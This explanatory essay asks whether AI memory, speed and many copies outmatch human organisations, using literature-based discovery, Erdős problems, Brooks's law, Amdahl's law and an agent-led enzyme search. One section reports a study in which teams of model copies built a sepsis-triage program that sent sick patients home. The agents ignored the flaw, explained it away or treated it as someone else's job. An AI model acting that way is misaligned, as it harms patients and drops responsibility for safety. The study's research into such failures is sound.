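The best-known example of what people miss in libraries comes from Don Swanson. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. He started by searching for articles on the disease, a few of which, according to *EpiphaNet*, reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous. He then searched for articles on blood that didn't mention Raynaud's, and learned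 from them that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Researchers had published both facts, but the two groups of articles did not cite each other.

Two years later, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported a trial with 32 patients. Fish oil lengthened the median time before an attack in the cold from 31 to 47 minutes. It helped only patients whose Raynaud's was not due to another illness. In that group, five of the eleven who took fish oil no longer had attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if fish oil had no effect, at least five of the six patients who stopped having attacks would be in the fish-oil group by chance about 12% of the time.

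Swanson's discovery supports both sides of the argument about tools. He made it with a library and a method, going through article titles by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. But the specialists had access to the same library and apparently never made the connection. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe six more links of this kind, including one between magnesium deficiency and migraine that more than a dozen research groups later supported. They think such links are common because scientists divide into specialties small enough for one person to follow, while the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the literature.

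Remembering all the articles would not have been enough either. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's and ranked it by the number of shared links. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a more refined measure put it 1,512th. Someone with perfect recall would have had over a thousand other ideas to consider first, unless they understood enough medicine to see why this one was promising. Swanson and Smalheiser's software only suggested possible links, because they found that recognising the meaningful ones took a lot of expertise.

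### Patel's question

By 2023, language models had read far more medicine than Swanson ever did. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that August, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that had memorised almost everything people had written hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much, Patel said, would notice that two different things caused the same symptom and see that this pointed to a cure. (No such person has ever existed, and Shereshevsky's example suggests that Patel may have been too optimistic about them.)

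Amodei said he didn't really have an answer. He suspected that models needed a fairly high level of skill as well as knowledge, and were "just on the cusp" of being able to combine what they knew. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen had replied, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them", but in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) he called this less clear and said Patel had still not heard a good answer.

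The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, suggested two explanations. A model's weights stop changing after training, so it can't learn from its own thoughts. Gwern compared this to severe amnesia, and he knew of no one with that condition who had produced a major new idea. A model also does nothing between questions, whereas people's minds wander and sometimes they have an idea about something they haven't considered for years. He proposed a program that would repeatedly pick two facts at random, ask a model to look for a connection between them, and have a second model discard the bad ideas. The blogger Sean Goedecke also blamed a lack of software around the models.

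Gwern expected his method to take a lot of computation, because nearly all pairs of facts yield nothing useful. The medical database that Swanson and Smalheiser used had eight million records in 1996, which form about 32 trillion pairs. If a model spent two seconds on each pair, the search would take one copy two million years, or a million copies two years. Perfect recall makes such a search possible, but it would be practical only with speed, many copies or good judgement about where to look.

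Models may not have that judgement by default. Rahaman (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, found that models asked for new ideas tend to recombine the most heavily studied parts of the literature. Rahaman built a system to look for sensible combinations that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. Using only papers from before 2025, the system picked out combinations that researchers published in 2025 at 36 times the rate of chance, but for strictly new combinations it did only about three times better than chance.

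### From finding papers to finding proofs

Much better answers to Patel have since come from mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, he did this partly because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved.

In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" one of these problems by finding a solution from twenty years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke said the model had done the same for ten problems and found partial progress on eleven more. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, another OpenAI executive then described these as new solutions to unsolved problems and later deleted the post. People made fun of OpenAI for this, but the achievement was interesting because mathematicians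 with search engines had overlooked these published solutions. A model that had read the literature therefore gave people something that being able to search it had not.

Models soon began to combine results as well as find them. Scientific American reported that AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025. Most of this help was literature search, but in many cases models pieced together existing theorems, often with a mathematician's help. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an AI system called Aristotle solved that problem in January 2026, and that a volunteer known for tracking down earlier solutions couldn't find one. Later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. Terence Tao said the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes (The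 Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*).

The clearest example came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model constructed arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> pairs, where ε is a fixed number greater than zero.

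The grid works because some complex numbers with simple fractions, such as 3/5 + 4*i*/5, have a size of exactly 1 (since 3² + 4² = 5²). Adding one of these to a point moves it one unit, so having more of them gives more pairs of points one unit apart. The model replaced the grid's number system with a sequence of ever larger systems that contain many more such numbers. Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that number theorists had known about these systems for decades and had already used them to design codes and pack spheres. Letting the systems grow without limit was new for this kind of problem, and most experts had probably believed the conjecture anyway.

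This is very close to what Patel asked for. The model used ideas already published in one field to settle a famous question in another. But earlier models had presumably read much of the same number theory and hadn't done this, which suggests Amodei was right that they lacked skill rather than knowledge.

Most of the other successes were less impressive. In one project described in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an AI system screened 700 of the problems listed as open, and mathematicians judged that it had dealt with 13. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026 and gave five AI models $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The paper adds that many of the problems AI had solved before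 were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods, though the unit distance problem was an exception.

A link between fields also has to help solve the original problem. *EULER* (2026) describes a system that looks for useful ideas in distant branches of mathematics but rejects any that only restate the problem. Searching distant fields solved eight of its test problems. The full system, which also tried direct approaches and neighbouring fields, solved 13.

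Patel's own example was medicine, where checking an idea is much slower. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that most possible paths between scientific concepts are meaningless, and that only experiments can show which of the rest are real. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a new enzyme system that AI agents had found by searching DNA databases, but nobody yet knew what it did. A model may therefore think of another treatment like fish oil in seconds, but doctors would still have to give it to patients for several weeks to test it.

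### Stored knowledge and fluid reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that current models make up for limited reasoning with very broad knowledge. He uses psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence (knowledge and practised skills) and fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something unfamiliar). In people the two usually go together, because nobody has the time or memory to learn very much without also learning quickly. An AI can train for far longer and store far more, so correct answers to hard questions in law, chemistry and medieval history are good evidence that a person is brilliant but much weaker evidence that a model is.

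Greenblatt's view fits the long wait for an answer to Patel's question and Epoch's finding that models doing its research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against it, because GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most human testers. However, skill at short games may not carry over to months of research.

He predicts that AI will eventually surpass people in fluid intelligence too. If it does, near-perfect recall could become much more valuable than it is now. A brilliant young mathematician who wants to use number theory in geometry may first have to study it for several years, while a model that becomes equally brilliant will already have learned it.

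## Whether organisations of people can match a faster mind

The young mathematician who needs number theory could also ask a number theorist instead of studying it for years. Nobody knows everything that goes into an airliner, but thousands of people can build one by combining what they know. Firms, laboratories and scientific fields already have far more memory and thinking time than any individual, which is partly why Chollet thinks most human intelligence is in civilisation rather than in individual brains.

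A large organisation can match even a very fast mind in total hours of thinking. A mind that ran at 10,000 times human speed, day and night, would do 87.6 million hours of thinking a year, as much as about 44,000 people working 2,000 hours each. That is the size of one big company, or roughly the size of the group of experts that Genewein and colleagues use as their benchmark for superintelligence. By the same count, one copy of GPT-6 Astra, at 14 times the speed of speech, matches about 61 people.

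The usual reply is that 44,000 people don't think as one mind. Each person has to communicate what they have read or worked out before the others can use it, which takes time and loses detail.

### Dividing the work and explaining it

If the audit firm divides the 2,000 pages of accounts among its twenty auditors at random, there is a 95% chance that pages 212 and 1,640 go to different people. To find the duplicate, the auditors would have to tell one another about the payments on their pages, and speech is a slow way to do that.

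In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured how slowly speech conveys information, using recordings of people reading the same texts aloud in 17 languages. They estimated the information in each syllable by how hard it was to predict from the one before. Japanese speakers spoke more syllables a second than Vietnamese speakers, but each Vietnamese syllable carried more information. The differences largely cancelled out, and the average was about 39 bits a second. An hour of talking at that rate conveys about 17.5 kilobytes, and a phone photo can easily take up a hundred times as much.

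Conversation is more efficient than this suggests, because people who know the same things can say a lot in a few words. "It's the Henderson case again" may remind a colleague of three months' work. The phrase acts like a chunk in working memory, and likewise works only for something both people have already learned. An experienced team therefore loses much less in conversation than a group of strangers, except when it meets something new.

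People also have to decide what is worth mentioning. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups to choose between candidates for student president. They gave some facts to every member and others to only one. One candidate was the best on the full set of facts, but did not look the best from any one member's share. The groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew, and usually missed the best candidate. In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 such studies and found that these groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. The auditor with page 212 is in a similar position, because the payment looks ordinary and there is no reason to bring it up.

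### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he explained that existing staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, the work has to be divided again, and everyone has more people to talk to. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of people who must coordinate.

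The table shows what happens if each pair needs half an hour a week, and everyone works 40 hours.

| People | Pairs | Hours each spends coordinating | Hours left for the whole team's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 190 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 24.5 | 775 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 249.5 | none |

The team of 500 is impossible, since a week has only 168 hours. Even the team of 50 would get more done if ten people left, because the remaining 40 would have 820 hours between them for their work.

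Firms with 500 employees exist because most of the employees never speak to one another. In a strict hierarchy, 500 people need only 499 links, one between each person and their boss. But a detail may then have to go through six links, three up and three down. If each person who passes it on has a 90% chance of including it, it has a 53% chance of arriving. A hierarchy saves time by leaving details out, but managers have to choose which ones before they know what will matter.

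A shared database avoids much of this. If all twenty auditors enter their payments in one spreadsheet, they can find the duplicate without a meeting, because the firm knows which details to record and how to compare them. An organisation can also use knowledge that nobody ever explains, as Zeiss does when it makes its mirrors. Noahpinion gives another example: Chinese firms that refine rare earths built up many small chemical tricks over four decades. So Smith's own examples show that the need for people to explain things to each other limits organisations less than he suggests, at least when organisations have decades to improve by trial and error.

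### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a group equivalent of IQ. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in their scores. That factor was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and if nobody dominated the conversation.

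Critics soon disputed both findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data from this and later studies in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. They pointed out that a few groups who barely tried could make one appear to exist, because such groups score badly on everything. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies in which members' IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking turns more equally.

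In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues answered with a combined analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Much of the data comes from the same circle of researchers, though, and the disagreement with Bates and Gupta is too large for chance alone to explain.

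If Woolley's team is right, organisations could become considerably more capable without hiring cleverer people, though critics argue that a group's performance depends on its members' abilities. The evidence on both sides comes mostly from small groups of strangers who worked together for a few hours. We can't infer much from it about a laboratory whose members have worked together for twenty years, let alone how that laboratory would do against a mind thousands of times faster.

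### Fifty thousand people against one

The chess game that Yudkowsky cited in arguing against Chollet is a better test, because it was long, difficult and against an exceptional individual. In 1999 more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played Garry Kasparov on a website run by Microsoft. Each side had 24 hours per move. Four young players recommended moves, and the crowd argued about them in an online forum and then voted. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked with forum members to collect and organise their analysis. On the tenth move the crowd surprised Kasparov with an idea new to high-level chess.

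Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put so much effort into a game. He later admitted to reading his opponents' forum, so he had their analysis as well as his own. Most of the voters were amateurs whom he could have beaten quickly in individual games.

Yudkowsky was right that 50,000 people didn't add up to a mind 50,000 times as good as one of theirs. But they did add up to one that could trouble the best player in the world. In 2025 more than 143,000 people played Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top-rated player, under similar conditions and drew. (It is hard to rule out that some of them consulted chess programs, which were by then far stronger than Carlsen.)

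A slow game of chess suits a crowd well because different people can study different continuations, and when someone finds a good one, the others can check it in a few minutes. A crowd would do far worse at three minutes a move, because it would have no time to talk. But if Kasparov had thought 10,000 times as fast, each 24-hour turn would have given him the equivalent of 27 years to consider his move.

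### Work that needs one mind

Bostrom also thinks that large groups do best on problems that divide into parts which people can solve and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain. The engineers who design a shuttle's engine don't need to understand its toilet, as long as someone has settled how much power, space and weight each part can have.

Mathematicians have done something similar with the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of one kind of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved the list complete over several decades, in more than 10,000 pages spread over hundreds of articles, far more than most people could write or even read. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in 1983 that they had finished. But one part of the proof was incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith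 needed about 1,200 more pages, published in 2004, to repair it.

A scientific field can produce a proof too long for almost any of its members, but may take two decades to fix a gap in it. If a page takes an hour to check, a mind 10,000 times as fast as ours could check a 10,000-page proof in an hour.

Someone has to decide how the shuttle's parts fit together, and this work is much harder to divide. Brooks thought the best software came from one designer or a very small number, supported by everyone else, because a system designed by a committee tends to lack a consistent plan. An organisation that follows his advice can use thousands of people for the details, but one or two people still have to keep the overall design in mind. A faster mind with a larger working memory would have its clearest advantage in that overall design.

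### When more AI agents help

Human organisations may face a rival organisation rather than a single fast mind, because an AI company can run thousands of copies of a model and organise them like a firm. These copies should avoid some of the losses that people suffer when they work together. A person needs ten minutes to read out a 2,000-token summary, while a model can write it in about 40 seconds and another can read it almost instantly. The time spent training newcomers, which Brooks described, also disappears if each new agent starts as a copy with the old one's memories. Genewein and colleagues expect that AIs could eventually build up a shared culture much faster than people, whose culture has to pass through "low bandwidth bottlenecks".

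However, most of today's agents still work together by sending each other text, and each has its own context window. Some information can be lost when one agent summarises what it knows and another interprets the summary. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this loss a "coordination tax". They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, software engineering and a planning game. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

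On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On the planning game, in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. These are relative changes, so a 70% drop would take a score of 50 down to 15. When a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding more agents usually made the results worse.

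Checking also limited how much errors grew before the final answer. They multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and nobody compared their results, and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work.

Equal budgets are a fair test of whether teams are efficient but a less fair test of what they can do, because a company in a race might pay for a hundred times as much computation if a hundred agents would finish first. Kim's team also used models that are now well behind the best. But a bigger budget wouldn't help much with the planning game, which is difficult because each step has to wait for the one before it.

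*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies Brooks's question to software agents and finds that structured coordination can keep the overhead down as teams grow, which human firms also discovered.

AI teams also have trouble listening to the member who knows best. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams fell short of their expert's performance by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when told who the expert was. The agents compromised between everyone's views instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did worse. Averaging would dilute the expert's view more as a team grows. If one auditor correctly puts an error at $480,000 and two colleagues think there is no error, the average is $160,000. With eight such colleagues, it falls to about $53,000. Compromising does make it harder for a single dishonest agent to mislead the others.

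### Someone else's job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of copies of the same model can behave quite differently from a single copy, even though they all have the same training. In one test, Anthropic's models had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

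The goals of catching 95% of sepsis cases and staying within the budget conflict. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14, and so missing at least half the cases. The models were told that each missed case is fatal.

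Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager divided the job among eight coders, all copies of the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's, which meant 16 or 17 more missed patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. The gap doesn't always grow with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one on another task.

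Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they noticed that the program was sending sick people home, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. A group chat or having agents review each other's code didn't reliably help. The team behaved like a single agent when the manager both wrote down what safety required at the start and put one coder in charge of it, with permission to change anyone's code.

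Missing more patients also saved money, which was the other goal, so the result doesn't simply show that the team was less intelligent. But nobody in the team seems to have weighed the two goals for the program as a whole, as the single agent did. The solution was similar to the one Brooks recommended for people, which was to make one person responsible for the whole, and faster communication didn't remove the need for it.

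### The search for an enzyme

Anthropic's search for new enzymes shows what a large team of agents can do when the work divides well. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). One agent did each task and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. After 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they had collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and written 19 reports for people to read.

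One report described an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a long row of evenly spaced repeats, like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent was reading the raw DNA beside the gene, as part of a side investigation, when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats and checked the literature.

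Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain that ordinary software might have missed what the agents found because it sorts DNA by features someone has chosen in advance. A human expert can notice an oddity that nobody thought to look for, but there aren't enough experts to read databases of this size. The agents could read far more of the data with something like an expert's attention.

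They did this without thinking as one mind. The sessions used 215.6 million tokens in total, or about 227,000 each, so a typical agent handled roughly a thousandth of the material. The pattern lay in one stretch of DNA, where a single agent could see all of it. If the clue had been a faint similarity between two stretches that different agents were reading, they might have missed it, just as the twenty auditors might miss the duplicate payment.

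A human organisation could also have done the reading, though more slowly and at much greater expense. At 240 words a minute, reading that many tokens would take about 11,200 hours, or fourteen weeks for a team of twenty.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says that people made Anthropic's discovery first. He told Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that the company's result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He doesn't allege deliberate copying, but thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human guidance and earlier knowledge than Anthropic suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic says that it didn't train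 Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". But even high-level direction can contain a lot of expertise, because someone had to know that reverse transcriptases were a promising place to look. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said that such AI systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field" (quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*, 2026).

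If Mestre is right, a small group of people had also managed what the agents did in a day, so the agents' advantage was speed. That wouldn't show that people can do as well without AI, because he used Claude extensively during his doctorate. Outsiders can't yet compare the two results because his work is unpublished. Other biologists object to calling the agents' result a discovery. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), one whose post went viral argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Neither group has yet announced what this cluster does.

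## How far the world limits faster and larger minds

To find out what the new enzyme system does, biologists will probably have to put it into living bacteria and infect them with viruses. Thinking faster won't make the bacteria grow faster, so even a very fast mind with an enormous memory may have to wait for results. It may also have to predict an outcome that depends partly on chance.

### Amdahl's law

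In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job saves only the time that part takes. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI researchers, who thought 1,000 times faster but still had to wait for their computers, were an example. In general, if thinking makes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

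Suppose a project takes ten years, half of it thinking and half waiting for experiments. Even infinitely fast thinking leaves five years of waiting, so the project can go at most twice as fast. If nine of the ten years are thinking, a thousandfold speedup cuts those nine years to about three days. The year of waiting remains, so the project goes about ten times as fast.

The table shows how much faster the whole project becomes.

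| Share that is thinking | Thinking 14 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 12.4 | 91 | 100 |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, faster thinking can at most halve the total time, and a mind 14 times as fast as ours already gets nearly all of that benefit. Even so, halving the time can be decisive. If two companies start the same ten-year project and only one has the fast mind, it can apply for the patent nearly five years before its rival.

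### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, believes that thinking is only part of science, and maybe a small part. His essay *Thinkism*, on his website The Technium, uses the title word for the idea that a clever enough mind could solve problems just by thinking about them. He imagines that an AI smarter than people appears in February 2045 and says that "not much" happens the next day.

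Kelly replies to a scenario in which such an AI learns to design proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories by email and uses them two days later to build microscopic machines. He objects that nobody can discover how cells age by reading existing papers, because they don't contain the necessary data. Physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer could simulate a cell at high speed, but someone would have to check the simulation against real cells, which take days or months to do anything interesting.

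Kelly is surely right about the next day. But existing data can contain much more than people have found in it. AlphaFold learned from old experiments, and Swanson got his idea about fish oil from published articles. Kelly also concludes that people can "relax" about a sudden transformation in their lifetime. That doesn't follow, because he accepts that AI could make discovery significantly faster and doesn't estimate by how much.

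### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, who worked in biology before he ran an AI company, imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal rate.

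Amodei's main reason is that much of the progress in biology comes from very few discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as gene editing and better microscopes. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than the number of experiments. Many also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many clever minds could pursue many of them at once.

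The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because biologists spent part of the 25 years waiting for data. They first had to work out what CRISPR was for, and they needed enough sequenced DNA to notice that it contained pieces of viruses.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. These views are consistent if delays are the main obstacle, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 years in one. Suppose every new treatment needs five experiments in a row, each lasting seven months. A thousand laboratories could develop a thousand treatments in about three years, but adding more laboratories would not produce any treatment within the first year.

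Amodei's estimate depends mostly on running more projects in parallel and choosing better ones. It could therefore hold even if thinking takes up less than 90% of a typical biology project, the share that a simple use of Amdahl's law would require. This makes the estimate an argument for copies and talent more than for a single fast mind.

He also thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. To have a good chance of detecting an effect, a simple trial needs roughly 16 ÷ *d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. A trial of a drug with an effect of 0.1 needs 1,600 patients per group, while one with an effect of 1 needs only 16. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, partly because they worked so well. But a trial of a drug against ageing has to last long enough for people to age, unless biologists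 find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

A critic quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, asks how anyone can be confident that these delays can't be shortened or avoided. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects AI to find ways around many of them in the long run, for instance by experimenting on cells instead of animals. Neither of them has much evidence about how long that would take.

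### Getting more from each experiment

Amdahl's law applies when the fast thinker does the same experiments as everyone else, but a better thinker may need fewer. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a day. Testing them one at a time could take almost three years. Mixing half the remaining compounds in one dish each day rules out half of them, so the right one is found in ten days.

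An even better method takes only one day. The experimenter gives each compound a number of ten binary digits and prepares ten dishes. The first dish contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The next morning, the experimenter reads off the right compound's number by writing 1 for each dish in which the bacteria have died and 0 for each of the others. This works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another. A laboratory with 1,024 dishes could also finish in a day by testing each compound separately, so a good idea can sometimes substitute for a large organisation, and vice versa. But neither can shorten the day it takes to see whether the bacteria die.

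Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, suggests that an AI could often avoid new experiments by testing its predictions against existing records. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game, then checking it. An AI could similarly learn about people from recorded conversations, processing vast numbers of them in parallel. He accepts that physics would probably need new experiments, but thinks an AI could gain a lot from subjects that don't need them, such as mathematics and software security.

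Records can be misleading, however. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis. It did well in tests on past patients but missed two thirds of sepsis cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. A cleverer developer might have noticed this problem in the records, but it took use in real hospitals to show how badly the tool performed.

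### What AI has sped up so far

In February 2025, the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London said he had given Google's "AI co-scientist" a question his team had spent about a decade answering. The team had found that certain genetic parasites of bacteria reach new species by using tails from different viruses. They had not published this, but within two days the AI put the same explanation at the top of its list. It had some help from an earlier paper by the team that contained part of the idea.

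Most of the team's decade of work went into finding out whether the explanation was true, so it isn't directly comparable to the two days. Starting with the right idea would have kept them from pursuing wrong ones, and Penadés thought it would have saved years, but they would still have had to do the experiments that confirmed it.

Drug development shows the same pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug for it in about 18 months, which usually takes several years. The company published results from a 71-patient trial in June 2025, more than four years later, and the drug still needed larger trials. If designing a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, designing it instantly makes the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Choosing drugs that are more likely to work could help more. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials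 fail. If only half failed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although no trial would be any shorter.

AI's effects are hard to see in the wider economy. Smith writes on Noahpinion that AI has become extremely capable, but most people live much as they did before and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, noting that electricity took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their factories first. This delay is also a wait, in this case for people and organisations to change. A company that reorganises sooner than its rivals can avoid some of it.

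### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the error that remains in a prediction however good the predictor, because the outcome is partly random or unmeasured. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

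*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, combines uncertainty that no forecaster can remove with the forecaster's own error. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, someone who says 60% expects 0.22, and someone who always says 50% expects 0.25. A perfect mind can therefore beat the forecaster who says 60% by only 0.01. But nobody knows the true chance of a war or an election result, so a score of 0.22 doesn't show how close a forecaster is to the best possible score.

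Chaotic systems are hard to predict even when nothing in them is random, because small measurement errors keep growing. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. In practice the gain is smaller, because errors in the smallest details grow faster. Extra speed or memory doesn't supply better measurements. Amodei expects that even an extremely powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people with computers can today.

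Sotala replies that even if prediction has a limit, people may be far from it. Weather forecasting supports him. In December 2024, Google DeepMind published GenCast, an AI system trained on four decades of weather records, which beat the leading conventional forecast on 97% of 1,320 measures. The improvement was useful but not dramatic, which fits both views. Sotala also points out that an AI may not need to see far ahead if it can react to events faster than its opponents. A chess player can't plan the whole game from the first move, but can still beat a weaker player by responding better at each turn.

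### Forecasting contests

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that could test these ideas. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They think human performance in both areas is already close to the irreducible error, though they add that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration or limited patience.

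One result from 2026 seems to contradict them. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won it before. In August, de Neufville had noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

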